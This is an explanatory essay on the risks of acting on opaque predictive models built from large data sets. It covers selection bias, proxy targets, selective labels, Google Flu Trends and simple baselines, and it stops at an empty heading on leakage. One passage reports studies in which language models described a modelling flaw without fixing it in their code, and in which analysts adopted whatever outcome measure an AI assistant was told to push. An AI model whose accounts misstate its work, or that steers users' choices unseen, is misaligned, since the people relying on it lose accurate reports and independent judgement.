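# Risks of acting on opaque models built from very large data sets

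## What an opaque model is and how acting on one goes wrong

Banks, hospitals, tax offices and police forces use predictive models to decide which loans, scans, tax returns or suspects need a closer look. A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something nobody yet knows about it, such as whether a borrower will repay or a tumour will come back. The model is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from the facts to the estimate. The method may be secret, they may lack the training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anybody to follow. A readable model, such as a short scoring rule that adds two points for one fact and three for another, lets a person retrace any result by hand.

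Opacity removes one of the ordinary ways of noticing that a model is inaccurate, though it does not cause the inaccuracy. A clerk who sees that a rule added points because a claimant moved house twice last year can ask whether that makes sense, but can't check the reasoning when shown only a score of 0.87. Harm occurs when someone acts on the score, for example by stopping a payment or sending a patient home. This danger is usually called model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. The definition includes misuse because even a sound estimate can do damage when someone treats it as proof.

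### From records to predictions

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division, for turning an input into an output. Programmers used to write all the rules of an algorithm themselves. Danaher (2016) explains in *What's happening inside the black box?* that they increasingly supply a few general principles and a large set of examples, from which the computer works out its own rules. This is called machine learning. A spam filter built this way uses features such as an email's header and key words to classify it as spam or not spam.

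A builder commonly trains a model on past cases whose outcomes are on record. Each case is a row of facts, called variables, together with the target, which is the recorded quantity the model is meant to predict. The training program starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It predicts the target for each row, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, often repeating this many thousands of times. The trained model is the same formula with its final weights. Nobody chose those weights one by one, and the formula runs even if nobody knows why they work.

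Often the target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A hospital that wants to know who is ill may have records only of who received treatment. Training also copies any systematic error in the data into the model, as *How we solve problems we don't fully understand* points out.

A model with enough weights can nearly memorise its training records, and it will then perform very well on them but fail on new ones. Builders therefore keep some records out of training and use them only for testing. These held-out data give a first fair estimate of how the model will perform on new cases.

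The model's output is usually a probability, and the operator (the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for its outputs) chooses a threshold above which cases are flagged. A false positive is a case that is flagged but shouldn't be, and a false negative is one that should be flagged but isn't. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 10 million claims a year and buys a model from a vendor. For each claim, the model predicts the chance that an investigation would find fraud, and it flags claims that score above a threshold. Of all the claims, 0.5% are actually fraudulent. The model performs as follows.

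| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims (50,000 a year) | 90% | 10% (false negatives) |
| Honest claims (9,950,000 a year) | 2% (false positives) | 98% |

The vendor built the model, but the agency is its operator, and the caseworkers who receive the flags are its users. The precision of the flag is the share of flagged claims that are truly fraudulent, and neither the 90% nor the 2% measures this.

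The two kinds of error do different harm and affect different people. In police work, according to *Rethinking criminal profiling through cognitive artificial intelligence*, a missed pattern may delay protective action, while a false positive may lead investigators to pursue someone without justification. At the agency, a false positive puts an honest family under investigation, perhaps without its payment in the meantime. A false negative loses public money and is much harder to detect, because families complain when they are wrongly investigated, but a fraud the model misses goes unnoticed unless the agency also investigates some unflagged claims.

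### Why organisations use opaque models

An agency with 10 million claims has few alternatives to using a model. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to read a claim, reading them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for roughly a thousand people. A model can score the same claims for a small fraction of the cost of employing them.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard to compare the model against. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) attributes the turn to data-driven decisions to the demonstrated limits of human decision-making and a search for objectivity. *How we solve problems we don't fully understand* acknowledges that errors and biases are endemic to machine learning, but also to human reasoning, especially gut instinct.

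Opaque models can also be more accurate. With a large sample, prediction generally improves as the builder adds subtler effects to the model, but each addition makes the model harder to read. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better* describes the philosophy behind black boxes as the view that reality is too complex for a formula a person can read, so the builder gives up readability to match reality more closely. The article's objection is that people who want predictions usually also want to know where they came from. The gain in accuracy may be large or nil for any given task, and the only way to find out is to compare opaque and readable models on that task.

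In *Revisiting big data optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) argue that organisations adopt these tools to raise efficiency, but that the tools do not always give individuals or communities more power or fairer treatment. They name bias, measurement error and over-reliance on prediction as persistent faults, especially where automated decisions replace human judgement. Widespread use also shifts power and affects public trust, which accuracy scores do not measure. Mahajan and Helbing called for a more balanced approach to big data in the 2025 version of the paper, and for a "fundamental reorientation" towards systemic resilience and participatory oversight in the published one.

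The earlier, milder conclusion is easier to defend, because a model can have these faults and still do as well as the clerks it replaced, and paper forms also contain measurement error. The list of faults is more useful as a guide to where to look for problems. Measurement error enters before training starts, and over-reliance begins after the model is built, so an operator who examines only the model can miss both.

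### Three sources of opacity, with different remedies

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity that people had tended to confuse: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of the method. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one may not work for another.

Secrecy is a choice, so people can reverse it. Danaher gives the two usual reasons for it. Companies want to stop competitors from copying a valuable product, and operators fear that people who know the rules will manipulate the input data to game them. He proposes changing the laws that protect secrecy or, where full publication would do harm, appointing auditors to inspect the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators inspect medicines.

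Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think both reasons weaker than operators make out. A disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming, on their analysis, only if four things are true together:

- the model relies on proxies loose enough to leave room for manipulation;
- the disclosure concerns facts that people can change;
- changing them is worth the trouble;
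- the change improves the score without improving the person's real eligibility.

Disclosing that the model uses a benefits claimant's age and past record does not help her game it, because she cannot change either. Cofone and Strandburg see no justification for trade secrecy where a government designs its own model, and little where it pays a firm for a custom one, because the contract price already covers the cost of invention. The case for secrecy is stronger for an off-the-shelf product, but they hold that even then regulators can ordinarily require disclosure of the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices.

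American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes it as opaque through trade secrecy alone, since anyone with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using it but required written warnings about its limitations and barred them from treating the score as decisive. This remedy did not fit the problem, because judges learn from the warnings that the tool has limits, but disclosure would have let people find out what those limits are.

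Publishing a model in full would not remove the opacity caused by a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read source code, let alone a table of weights. The remedy is education, or specialists who can explain the model to others; Burrell suggested training journalists to do this. For an organisation, the equivalent is a member of staff with the skill and time to read the vendor's documentation.

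Even a specialist who could understand a model in principle may fail to in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to examine fully, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds a further obstacle in the training process. Like complex natural systems, the training of a neural network (a formula built from many layers of simple units) involves feedback, sensitivity to context, and sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means that a small difference at the start can lead to a very different result. A reader with a complete log of the training would therefore still struggle to explain why the model turned out as it did.

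Writers disagree about how to deal with this kind of opacity. Danaher thinks the only cure is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on such methods, and he considers secrecy the easiest source of opacity to address. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) nearly reverses that order, arguing that secrecy can be hard to solve and is sometimes not worth solving, while explanation tools can address both lack of knowledge and complexity. The dispute is partly about what counts as a cure. Danaher wants people to be able to understand the rules the model actually uses. An explanation tool gives them an account they can understand, which helps only to the extent that it matches the model.

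*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers an alternative to Burrell's scheme. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which concerns power structures; "standard" opacity, which concerns processing methods; and "deep" opacity, which concerns what information a data set holds once new methods or additional data arrive. For example, a file of benefit claims that looks harmless today might reveal illness when combined with another file. Deep opacity is a serious problem for privacy, but Burrell's three sources are more useful for deciding whether to act on a score.

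The benefits agency could well face all of them. A disclosure clause in the contract would deal with the vendor's secrecy, and a statistician on staff would make up for the caseworkers' unfamiliarity. But if the formula has a million weights, the agency still could not follow it, and would have to either use a simpler model or rely on tests showing that this one works.

### Two senses of "very large"

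A data set can be very large because it has many records or many variables. Many records can hide bias, because they reduce random error but not systematic error, so a wrong answer looks precise. Many variables produce chance patterns, because some of the thousands of candidates will match the target by luck. The agency has both problems if it holds several hundred facts on each of its 10 million claims.

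Training data also involves a trade-off between size and quality, which *How we solve problems we don't fully understand* describes. More elaborate models need more data, and careful collection becomes less affordable as the amount needed grows. Builders then tend to use whatever records exist.

A computer recognises correlations between variables, but which of them matter depends on context that someone has to supply. *Cancer research in the era of next-generation sequencing and big data* calls it unfounded to expect algorithms to pick out, more or less automatically, what is interesting and important in a mass of unstructured data. The sheer volume of data encourages this expectation.

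### Misunderstanding and inattention

People who hold that hope misunderstand the model. Inattention is a different failure, in which the operator knows the model's limits but no longer checks for them.

Even the builders of a model can misunderstand it, as the forecasting system EMBERS shows. Academic teams developed it from 2012 for a research agency of the US intelligence services, to forecast events such as civil unrest and disease outbreaks in nine Latin American countries from tweets, newspapers and government reports. It judged the emotional tone of these texts using ANEW, a list of English words with a score for the feeling each one carries. In Brookings' *Forecasting and predictive analytics*, Heather Roff traced the scores to a 1999 study in which two researchers asked introductory psychology students at the University of Florida to rate words on a scale of 1 to 9. "Diploma" and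 "graduate" scored near the top, and all the religious words on the list were Christian. A Spanish adaptation in 2007 had found marked differences from the English scores. The designers of EMBERS, Roff writes, did not take the time to investigate whether the list suited their purpose, and no amount of Latin American text could correct for that. She does not count the forecasts that failed because of the list, so it is unclear how much damage it did.

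*Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* describes a focus group discussion of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. One participant imagined clinicians reasoning that the system gives "90% of the right answers why should I worry about the other 10%". A clinician who thinks this way is inattentive rather than misinformed, because she knows about the 10% but has stopped looking for it. The remark expresses a worry and is not evidence of how often clinicians behave this way.

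The two failures need different remedies. Better information can correct a misunderstanding but does little for inattention, because an inattentive person already has the information. Addressing inattention requires changes to the work, such as how many cases a person handles, how much time each one gets, and whether anybody notices a skipped check. At the benefits agency, a manager who reads the 90% as the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent misunderstands the model. A caseworker who knows what the figure means but approves flags without reading them, because the last two hundred looked fine, is inattentive.

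One failure can also turn into the other. Suppose the agency tests the model carefully in its first year, confirms the 90% and the 2%, and then stops testing. People who commit fraud change their methods, but the old figures stay in the staff manual. Two years later the caseworkers still believe those figures, which are no longer true.

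## Checking what the data and the target measure

The benefits agency's figures can also be wrong from the first day. The vendor measured the 90% and the 2% on a set of past claims. Those figures apply to the agency only if the past claims resemble the ones it receives and the records use the agency's definition of "fraud". A test on held-out data checks neither condition, because the held-out records come from the same set and were labeled the same way.

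### Why more records do not cure a biased collection

Many large data sets cover only the people who filled in the form, used the app or came to the office. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the difference between the average of such a data set and the average of the whole population. He took up the problem after an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of the population.

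Suppose we want the share of a population of N people who are vaccinated. Give each person a 1 if vaccinated and a 0 if not, and a second number that is 1 if the data set includes them and 0 if it doesn't. Multiply the two numbers for each person, average the products over the whole population, and divide by the fraction of people recorded, n/N. The result is the average among the recorded people. Subtract the true average, and what remains is the covariance of the two numbers (a measure of how far they move together) divided by n/N. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. The standard deviation of the second number depends only on the fraction recorded, so it combines with the division by n/N into a single term in n and N:

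error = (correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured) × √((N − n)/n) × (standard deviation of the quantity)

Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the data, provided the recorded values are true.

In a random sample, chance alone decides who is included, so the correlation between being included and the value being measured is tiny. It is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, which is small enough to cancel the effect of a large population on the error. When people select themselves, nothing keeps the correlation that small.

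Suppose half of a country's 255 million adults are vaccinated, so the standard deviation is 0.5. An online survey collects 250,000 answers, and the correlation between answering and being vaccinated is only 0.005. In this example, that small correlation means about 11 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered, compared with 8 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. The middle term, the square root of the ratio of adults who didn't answer to those who did, is about 31.9. The error is therefore 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points, and the survey reports 58% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error would be just 0.2 points either way, because it takes account only of the number of answers.

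The effective sample size expresses the same loss as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected error. It is roughly n/(N − n) divided by the square of the correlation. Here it is about 39, so a quarter of a million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 39 random ones would. With the correlation still at 0.005, the survey would need 15 million answers to match a random sample of 2,500. Sending twice as many invitations in the same way might not help at all, because if both groups' response rates double, the correlation rises enough to offset the larger sample and the estimate stays at 58%.

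Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". His identity is hard to use because nobody can calculate the correlation from the data set alone, which contains no one who went unrecorded. The calculation needs the true average from an outside source, such as an election result. Using the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

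The identity covers averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper. The identity still matters for predictive models because a model's measured error rate is an average over recorded cases. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) restates the identity for machine learning to explain why more data can mislead. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) examines passively collected data and likewise concludes that adding more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling.

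### The dispute over the vaccine surveys

Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination could be checked directly, which is rare, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

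| Survey | Typical number of answers | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, with tablets and internet access for those who lacked them | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau held | 14 points |
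| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |

The 95% confidence intervals of the smallest survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The largest had an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. Adults with no education beyond high school make up 39% of the American adult population but were only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting (counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily). The Facebook survey did not weight on education. The Census Bureau's survey weighted on both education and race, but its estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high, so its respondents must have differed from other people in some way it had not corrected for.

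Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German survey estimates of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 with a benchmark. The difference was statistically significant for 29 estimates, 24 of which were too high. The median error was 9.8 points.

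Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* to an earlier draft that had put the effective sample size at 20. They accepted that the survey overstated vaccination, but they had built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in individual cities, which required a large sample. A steady bias does little harm to such work because it cancels out in week-to-week comparisons.

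Reinhart and Tibshirani's best evidence concerns ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a government might do to decide where to send help. Twenty random people are too few to rank fifty states. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 respondents to rank the states as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021, one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also showed that the correlation in Meng's identity can rise because more people are getting vaccinated, even if everybody's willingness to answer stays the same, so a rising correlation does not prove that a survey is getting worse.

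Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that the calculation doesn't separate errors caused by who answers from errors caused by untrue answers. Suppose an interviewer draws a perfect random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated correlation would be large even though the selection was faultless. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, so an unvaccinated person could answer yes because a relative had. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggested that this might have made it easier to answer honestly. Their objection matters much more for repairing a survey than for deciding whether to rely on the national figure, which was 17 points off whatever the cause.

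They conclude more broadly that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose. Meng made much the same point in 2018, when he described data quality as relative to a particular study. The unresolved disagreement was over trends. In their preprint, published after the reply, Bradley and colleagues maintained that both large surveys had exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as the level of vaccination.

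*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) tested both claims on the Indian version of the Facebook survey as well as the American one. In India, the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 answers a week and overstated vaccination by 37 points on average. A telephone survey of a probability sample of about 2,700 people overstated it by 14 points. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. Three quarters of the weighted Facebook sample had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults in the census.

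Estimates of week-to-week changes were far more accurate. Their median effective sample size was 1,922 in India and 10,113 in the United States, where the same survey's estimate of the level was only about as accurate as one from 15 random answers. This supports the designers, but it doesn't refute Bradley and colleagues. The median error in the American weekly change was 0.7 points, while the true rate was rising by three or four points a week. Thirteen such errors in the same direction add up to about 9 points, which is most of the growth in the survey's error that spring. A trend from a biased source is therefore more reliable over a week than over a season, and occasional checks against a count make it safer to use.

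### When the target is a proxy

A data set can include everybody and still mislead if it records the wrong thing. The best-known example is an American health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Health systems used algorithms of this kind to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the model predicted what each patient's care would cost. According to Zhang and Coston's summary in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the predictions appeared to match actual costs for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

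A model can predict cost accurately and still understate how much care some patients need. Suppose one group of patients receives 90% of the care it needs and another only 70%, perhaps because its members live further from a clinic. A patient who needs $10,000 of care will cost $9,000 in the first group and $7,000 in the second, and an accurate model will predict those costs. A patient in the second group must need nearly $12,900 of care to have a predicted cost of $9,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will turn away some people in the second group who need more care than some it admits from the first. Testing how well the model predicts cost won't reveal this fault, because the predictions are correct.

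### Fraud is on record only where someone looked

The benefits agency's target has a different defect. The agency's files record fraud only in claims that somebody investigated, and caseworkers did not pick those claims at random. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose the 10 million claims are split equally between city and country, and 0.5% are fraudulent in each. The agency has long concentrated on cities, so it investigates 4% of city claims and 1% of country claims, chosen at random within each area.

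| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Investigated | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraud found | 1,000 | 250 |
| Fraud found, as a share of all claims | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Fraud found, as a share of investigated claims | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the builder treats every uninvestigated claim as honest, city claims appear four times as likely to be fraudulent as country claims, and the model learns where the agency used to investigate most. Training only on investigated claims corrects this error in the example, because the agency chose which claims to investigate at random within each area. Real caseworkers, however, follow hunches. If they investigated a claim because of a telephone remark that nobody wrote down, the investigated claims differ from the rest in a way the model cannot correct for.

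The vendor's 90% has the same weakness. If it comes from files like these, it is the share of *discovered* fraud that the model flags, and it leaves out any kind of fraud that investigators have never thought to look for. Once the model starts selecting claims for investigation, its selections also affect the next year's records.

### Past decisions can also change the outcome

Sometimes the outcome is recorded for everyone, but an earlier decision has changed it. For example, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, and they want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do nothing. Children whose cases they did investigate may have received services that kept them safe. Those children look low-risk in the records, so a model trained on everyone may recommend not investigating reports about similar children.

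One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. This gives the right answer under two main assumptions. The data must record everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome, and they must include some untreated cases of every kind the model will make predictions about.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models, which analysts increasingly use to write this sort of code, detect the problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and job training that required predicting the outcome without intervention. They used seven versions of the instructions, with varying amounts of guidance, and collected 9,240 responses.

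| Share of responses whose code aimed at the right quantity | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six models tested in August 2026, told in plain words how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, told the same | 100% | 99% | 99% |

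When the instructions specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, both sets reached 99% or more. The newer models evidently could write the right code but seldom did so without those instructions. Job training may be the exception because its data come from a famous study that researchers have used for decades to teach this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included that literature.

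The models' explanations were a poor guide to their code. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses described the problem but did not fix it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the predictions did not estimate risk without intervention, so a careful reader would have been alerted. But even when told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models named an assumption behind the method in only 21% of correct responses.

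The results have limits. Another language model scored the responses, although on the main question it agreed with an author's reading in 104 of the 105 responses checked from the newer models. Nobody ran the code, and the child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic. The study also did not test whether responses questioned the use of proxies. Its health-care task used cost as the outcome, so a response could get full marks and still repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found, which was to treat cost as a measure of health need.

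Expert oversight may not catch a badly chosen target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour. An analyst who leaves the choice of measure open is likely to accept the one the assistant suggests.

### A procedure before training or buying

An operator can do most of the checking with a page of writing and one small but expensive sample. It should do so before training a model or signing a contract, while the target is still easy to change.

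The first step is to write down who is missing from the data. This means naming the population the model will be used on, then tracing how cases get into the data and noting who drops out at each stage. A survey misses people without a phone number on file, people who never received the invitation and people who ignored it. The benefits agency's data leave out all the claims nobody investigated, and perhaps paper claims that nobody typed in. The next step is to compare the make-up of the data with a census or a full register. The data fail this check if a group's share is far too small, as with adults without college education in the Facebook survey. A good match is only weak reassurance. The Indian telephone survey matched the census closely on age, sex, education and rural residence, but was still 14 points out.

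Next, the agency can compare the large data set with a small sample that it trusts. It could draw 10,000 claims at random and investigate every one. At a fraud rate of 0.5% it would expect to find about 50 frauds, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%. A thousand claims would yield only about five, too few to learn much from. If the rate implied by the main files lies well outside that range, the files are biased, and the agency can use Meng's identity to convert the gap into an effective sample size. The same 50 cases allow a rough check of the vendor's claims. A model that catches 90% of fraud should flag about 45 of them, and if it flags only 30, the agency should not rely on the brochure's figure. If investigators skip difficult cases, however, the small sample will also suffer from selection bias. An unusually low completion rate in one office or for one type of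 claim would be a sign of this.

Where no trusted sample exists, the operator can use a plausible correlation from a similar data set that someone has checked, as Meng suggests, and check whether the error it implies would change the decision. If an 8-point error would reverse the decision, the operator needs better data before acting.

The target also needs a written statement, such as "we predict the cost of care because we cannot record the need for it, and the two differ for people who have trouble getting care". A team that cannot say how the two differ has not yet looked for a gap. Analysts can check for one by taking people from different groups who have the same score and measuring what the proxy stands for in another way, such as a medical examination. A consistent difference between the groups means that the proxy is failing, even if the model predicts it accurately.

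Finally, somebody should read the code itself, whether a person or a program wrote it. Zhang and Coston recommend checking which columns serve as the outcome, the predictors and the past decision, which records the model trains on, how the code weights them and how it produces predictions. They have not tested this checklist in real workplaces, but each item has a definite answer. At the agency, the most informative check is how the code records a claim that nobody investigated. If it records the claim as not fraudulent, the model is learning from the agency's past choices about which claims to investigate.

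## Testing for chance patterns, leakage and failure to beat a simple rule

A model can fail even when its records are sound and its target is the right one. Google Flu Trends had a well-defined target, the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The CDC publishes this figure every week, but with a delay, so Google tried to estimate the current share from people's searches.

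### Google Flu Trends

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC, kept the 45 terms that matched best and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. On test data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, close to the maximum of 1. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the estimates are far off. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

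In 2009 the model missed an outbreak of swine flu that came outside the usual season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), published in *Science*, describes the first version as part flu detector and part winter detector. The engineers had removed some terms by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which follow the flu only because both peak in winter. The article treats those terms as a warning that the engineers should have heeded, because other terms that merely followed the calendar could also have got onto the list and been harder to recognise.

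Google responded by raising the number of terms to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's. Ordinary statistical methods could have removed part of the error, because one week's error helped to predict the next week's and the size of the error varied with the time of year.

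*The Parable of Google Flu* considers changes to Google's search engine a more likely cause of the model's two years of overestimates than frightening news coverage. Many people blamed the coverage because it makes healthy people search for flu, and it may have contributed, but it can't easily explain overestimates that lasted so long. Google's blog reported 86 changes to the search engine for June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 the engine had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold could then end up searching for flu because Google had suggested it. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. A change in the relation between data and target after a model is built is called drift, and here the model's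 own operator may have caused it. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never disclosed the 45 search terms the model used, and the few examples it released appear to have been misleading.

The most damaging comparison for Google's model was with a simple formula that used only past CDC figures and the time of year. The formula had a mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring direction) of 0.311 percentage points, while Google's was 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information that the official figures lacked. Google could have had this improvement all along by correcting its estimates against each new CDC report. Its engineers instead considered whether their model was too simple, updated it in 2013 and 2014, and shut it down in 2015.

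### How close a match luck can produce

Correlations run from −1 to 1. Two unrelated series should have a correlation of 0, but chance usually produces a small one, typically about 1/√n for n independent data points. For 1,152 points, this is 0.03. Among 50 million unrelated series, the strongest chance correlation will be about 5.6 times as large, or roughly 0.17. This is still weak, so by this calculation chance could not have produced Google's close matches.

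With only 30 points, the same shortcut gives 5.6 × 0.18, or slightly more than 1. A correlation can't exceed 1, so we need the exact distribution. An unrelated series has about one chance in 71 million of a correlation stronger than 0.83 in either direction, so a collection of 50 million such series has roughly even odds of containing at least one with a correlation that strong.

The flu data behaved more like 30 independent points than the 1,152 that the calculation assumes. Flu rises and falls over months, so if this week's figure is high, next week's probably will be too, and the same goes for many searches. Two series that each rise slowly will look related if they happen to rise at the same time, and each extra week of the same rise adds little evidence. A common estimate of the number of independent points is the total multiplied by (1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the correlations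 of the two series with their own previous values. If both are 0.975, then 1,152 weekly points carry only about as much information as 29 independent ones. Google's points also came from several regions with overlapping flu seasons, and they covered only about four winters, so any search that peaks every January will match them.

Held-out data did not expose the problem, because the test period contained another ordinary winter, and a model that only detected winter would still pass. A stricter threshold for accepting variables helps more. The econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021) gives an example in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and 10,000 candidate variables, all irrelevant, and accepts only those whose match would occur by chance one time in 10,000. On average, the analyst will accept one. The threshold must be stricter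 for longer lists of candidates, since with 50 million the analyst would accept about 5,000 irrelevant variables. It must also allow for observations that are not independent.

The benefits agency holds only several hundred facts about each claim, but the builder may also test every pair of facts, and 500 facts make nearly 125,000 pairs.

### Last week's figure as a competitor

A baseline is a simple rule that a complex model must beat to justify its use. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested about the simplest possible baseline for flu, predicting that flu's share of doctor visits this week will equal last week's. They compared it with Google's model for every week from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's model. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions.

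The choice of baseline greatly affects how good a model looks. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the figure from a year earlier instead, the average error was 0.73 points. Anyone using that rule as the baseline would have concluded that Google's model was excellent.

Castle accepts that last week's figure beat Google, but she attributes its success to adaptability instead of simplicity. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of visits for years, then jumps to 5% and stays there. A model built around the old average will be off by about 3 points every week until somebody re-estimates it. Last week's figure is off by 3 points once, and then predicts 5%. A rule that always predicts the long-run average is also very simple, but it would fail just as the complex model does. Last week's figure also includes that week's random noise, and it is too low when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases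 double every week, it always predicts half the true number. Castle also cites research in which searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped forecast flu.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered that their rule has no adjustable numbers and so cannot overfit, or mistake accidents in past data for lasting patterns. They also objected that cutting 50 million terms to 45 had not kept Google's model from failing, and that no threshold protects against an unexpected shock. The point about shocks is good, but the example of the 45 terms is weaker because Google kept the terms that performed best rather than applying the strict threshold Castle recommends. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that adds 44% of the latest week's change, and it reduced the average error only slightly.

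In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that flu in one country is a narrow basis for a general claim about simple rules. They add that several studies of flu and other diseases got better results by averaging the forecasts of different models. But they agree with Castle that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules. Castle's explanation also helps in choosing those rules, because it implies that at least one should update itself where conditions can change abruptly.

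### The Fragile Families Challenge

Baselines matter outside forecasting too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes for families in a study that has followed them since their children were born: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver was laid off or took part in job training. According to VentureBeat, the organisers supplied 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, along with the outcomes for half of them. They scored the entries against outcomes they had withheld.

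The 160 teams built more than 3,000 models, many of them with complex methods. Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020) describes even the best as only marginally better than a regression (a weighted sum) on four variables that an expert in the field chose. Even that margin may be slightly overstated, because the best entry was selected for its score on the held-out families, and the top score among 160 entries is usually partly due to luck.

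Identifying the most predictable outcomes is harder. In the training data, 6% of families had experienced an eviction, 21% a layoff and 23% job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* argues that such differences make the Challenge's scores difficult to compare across outcomes. The baseline also predicted some outcomes better than others.

The poor predictions could mean that luck plays a large part in people's lives, or that the study failed to record something important. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for the reasons in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Whether the cause is luck or missing information, a more complex model of the same records would be unlikely to help much. An operator whose opaque model barely beats a four-variable model should consider this before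 paying for a larger one.

### Leakage

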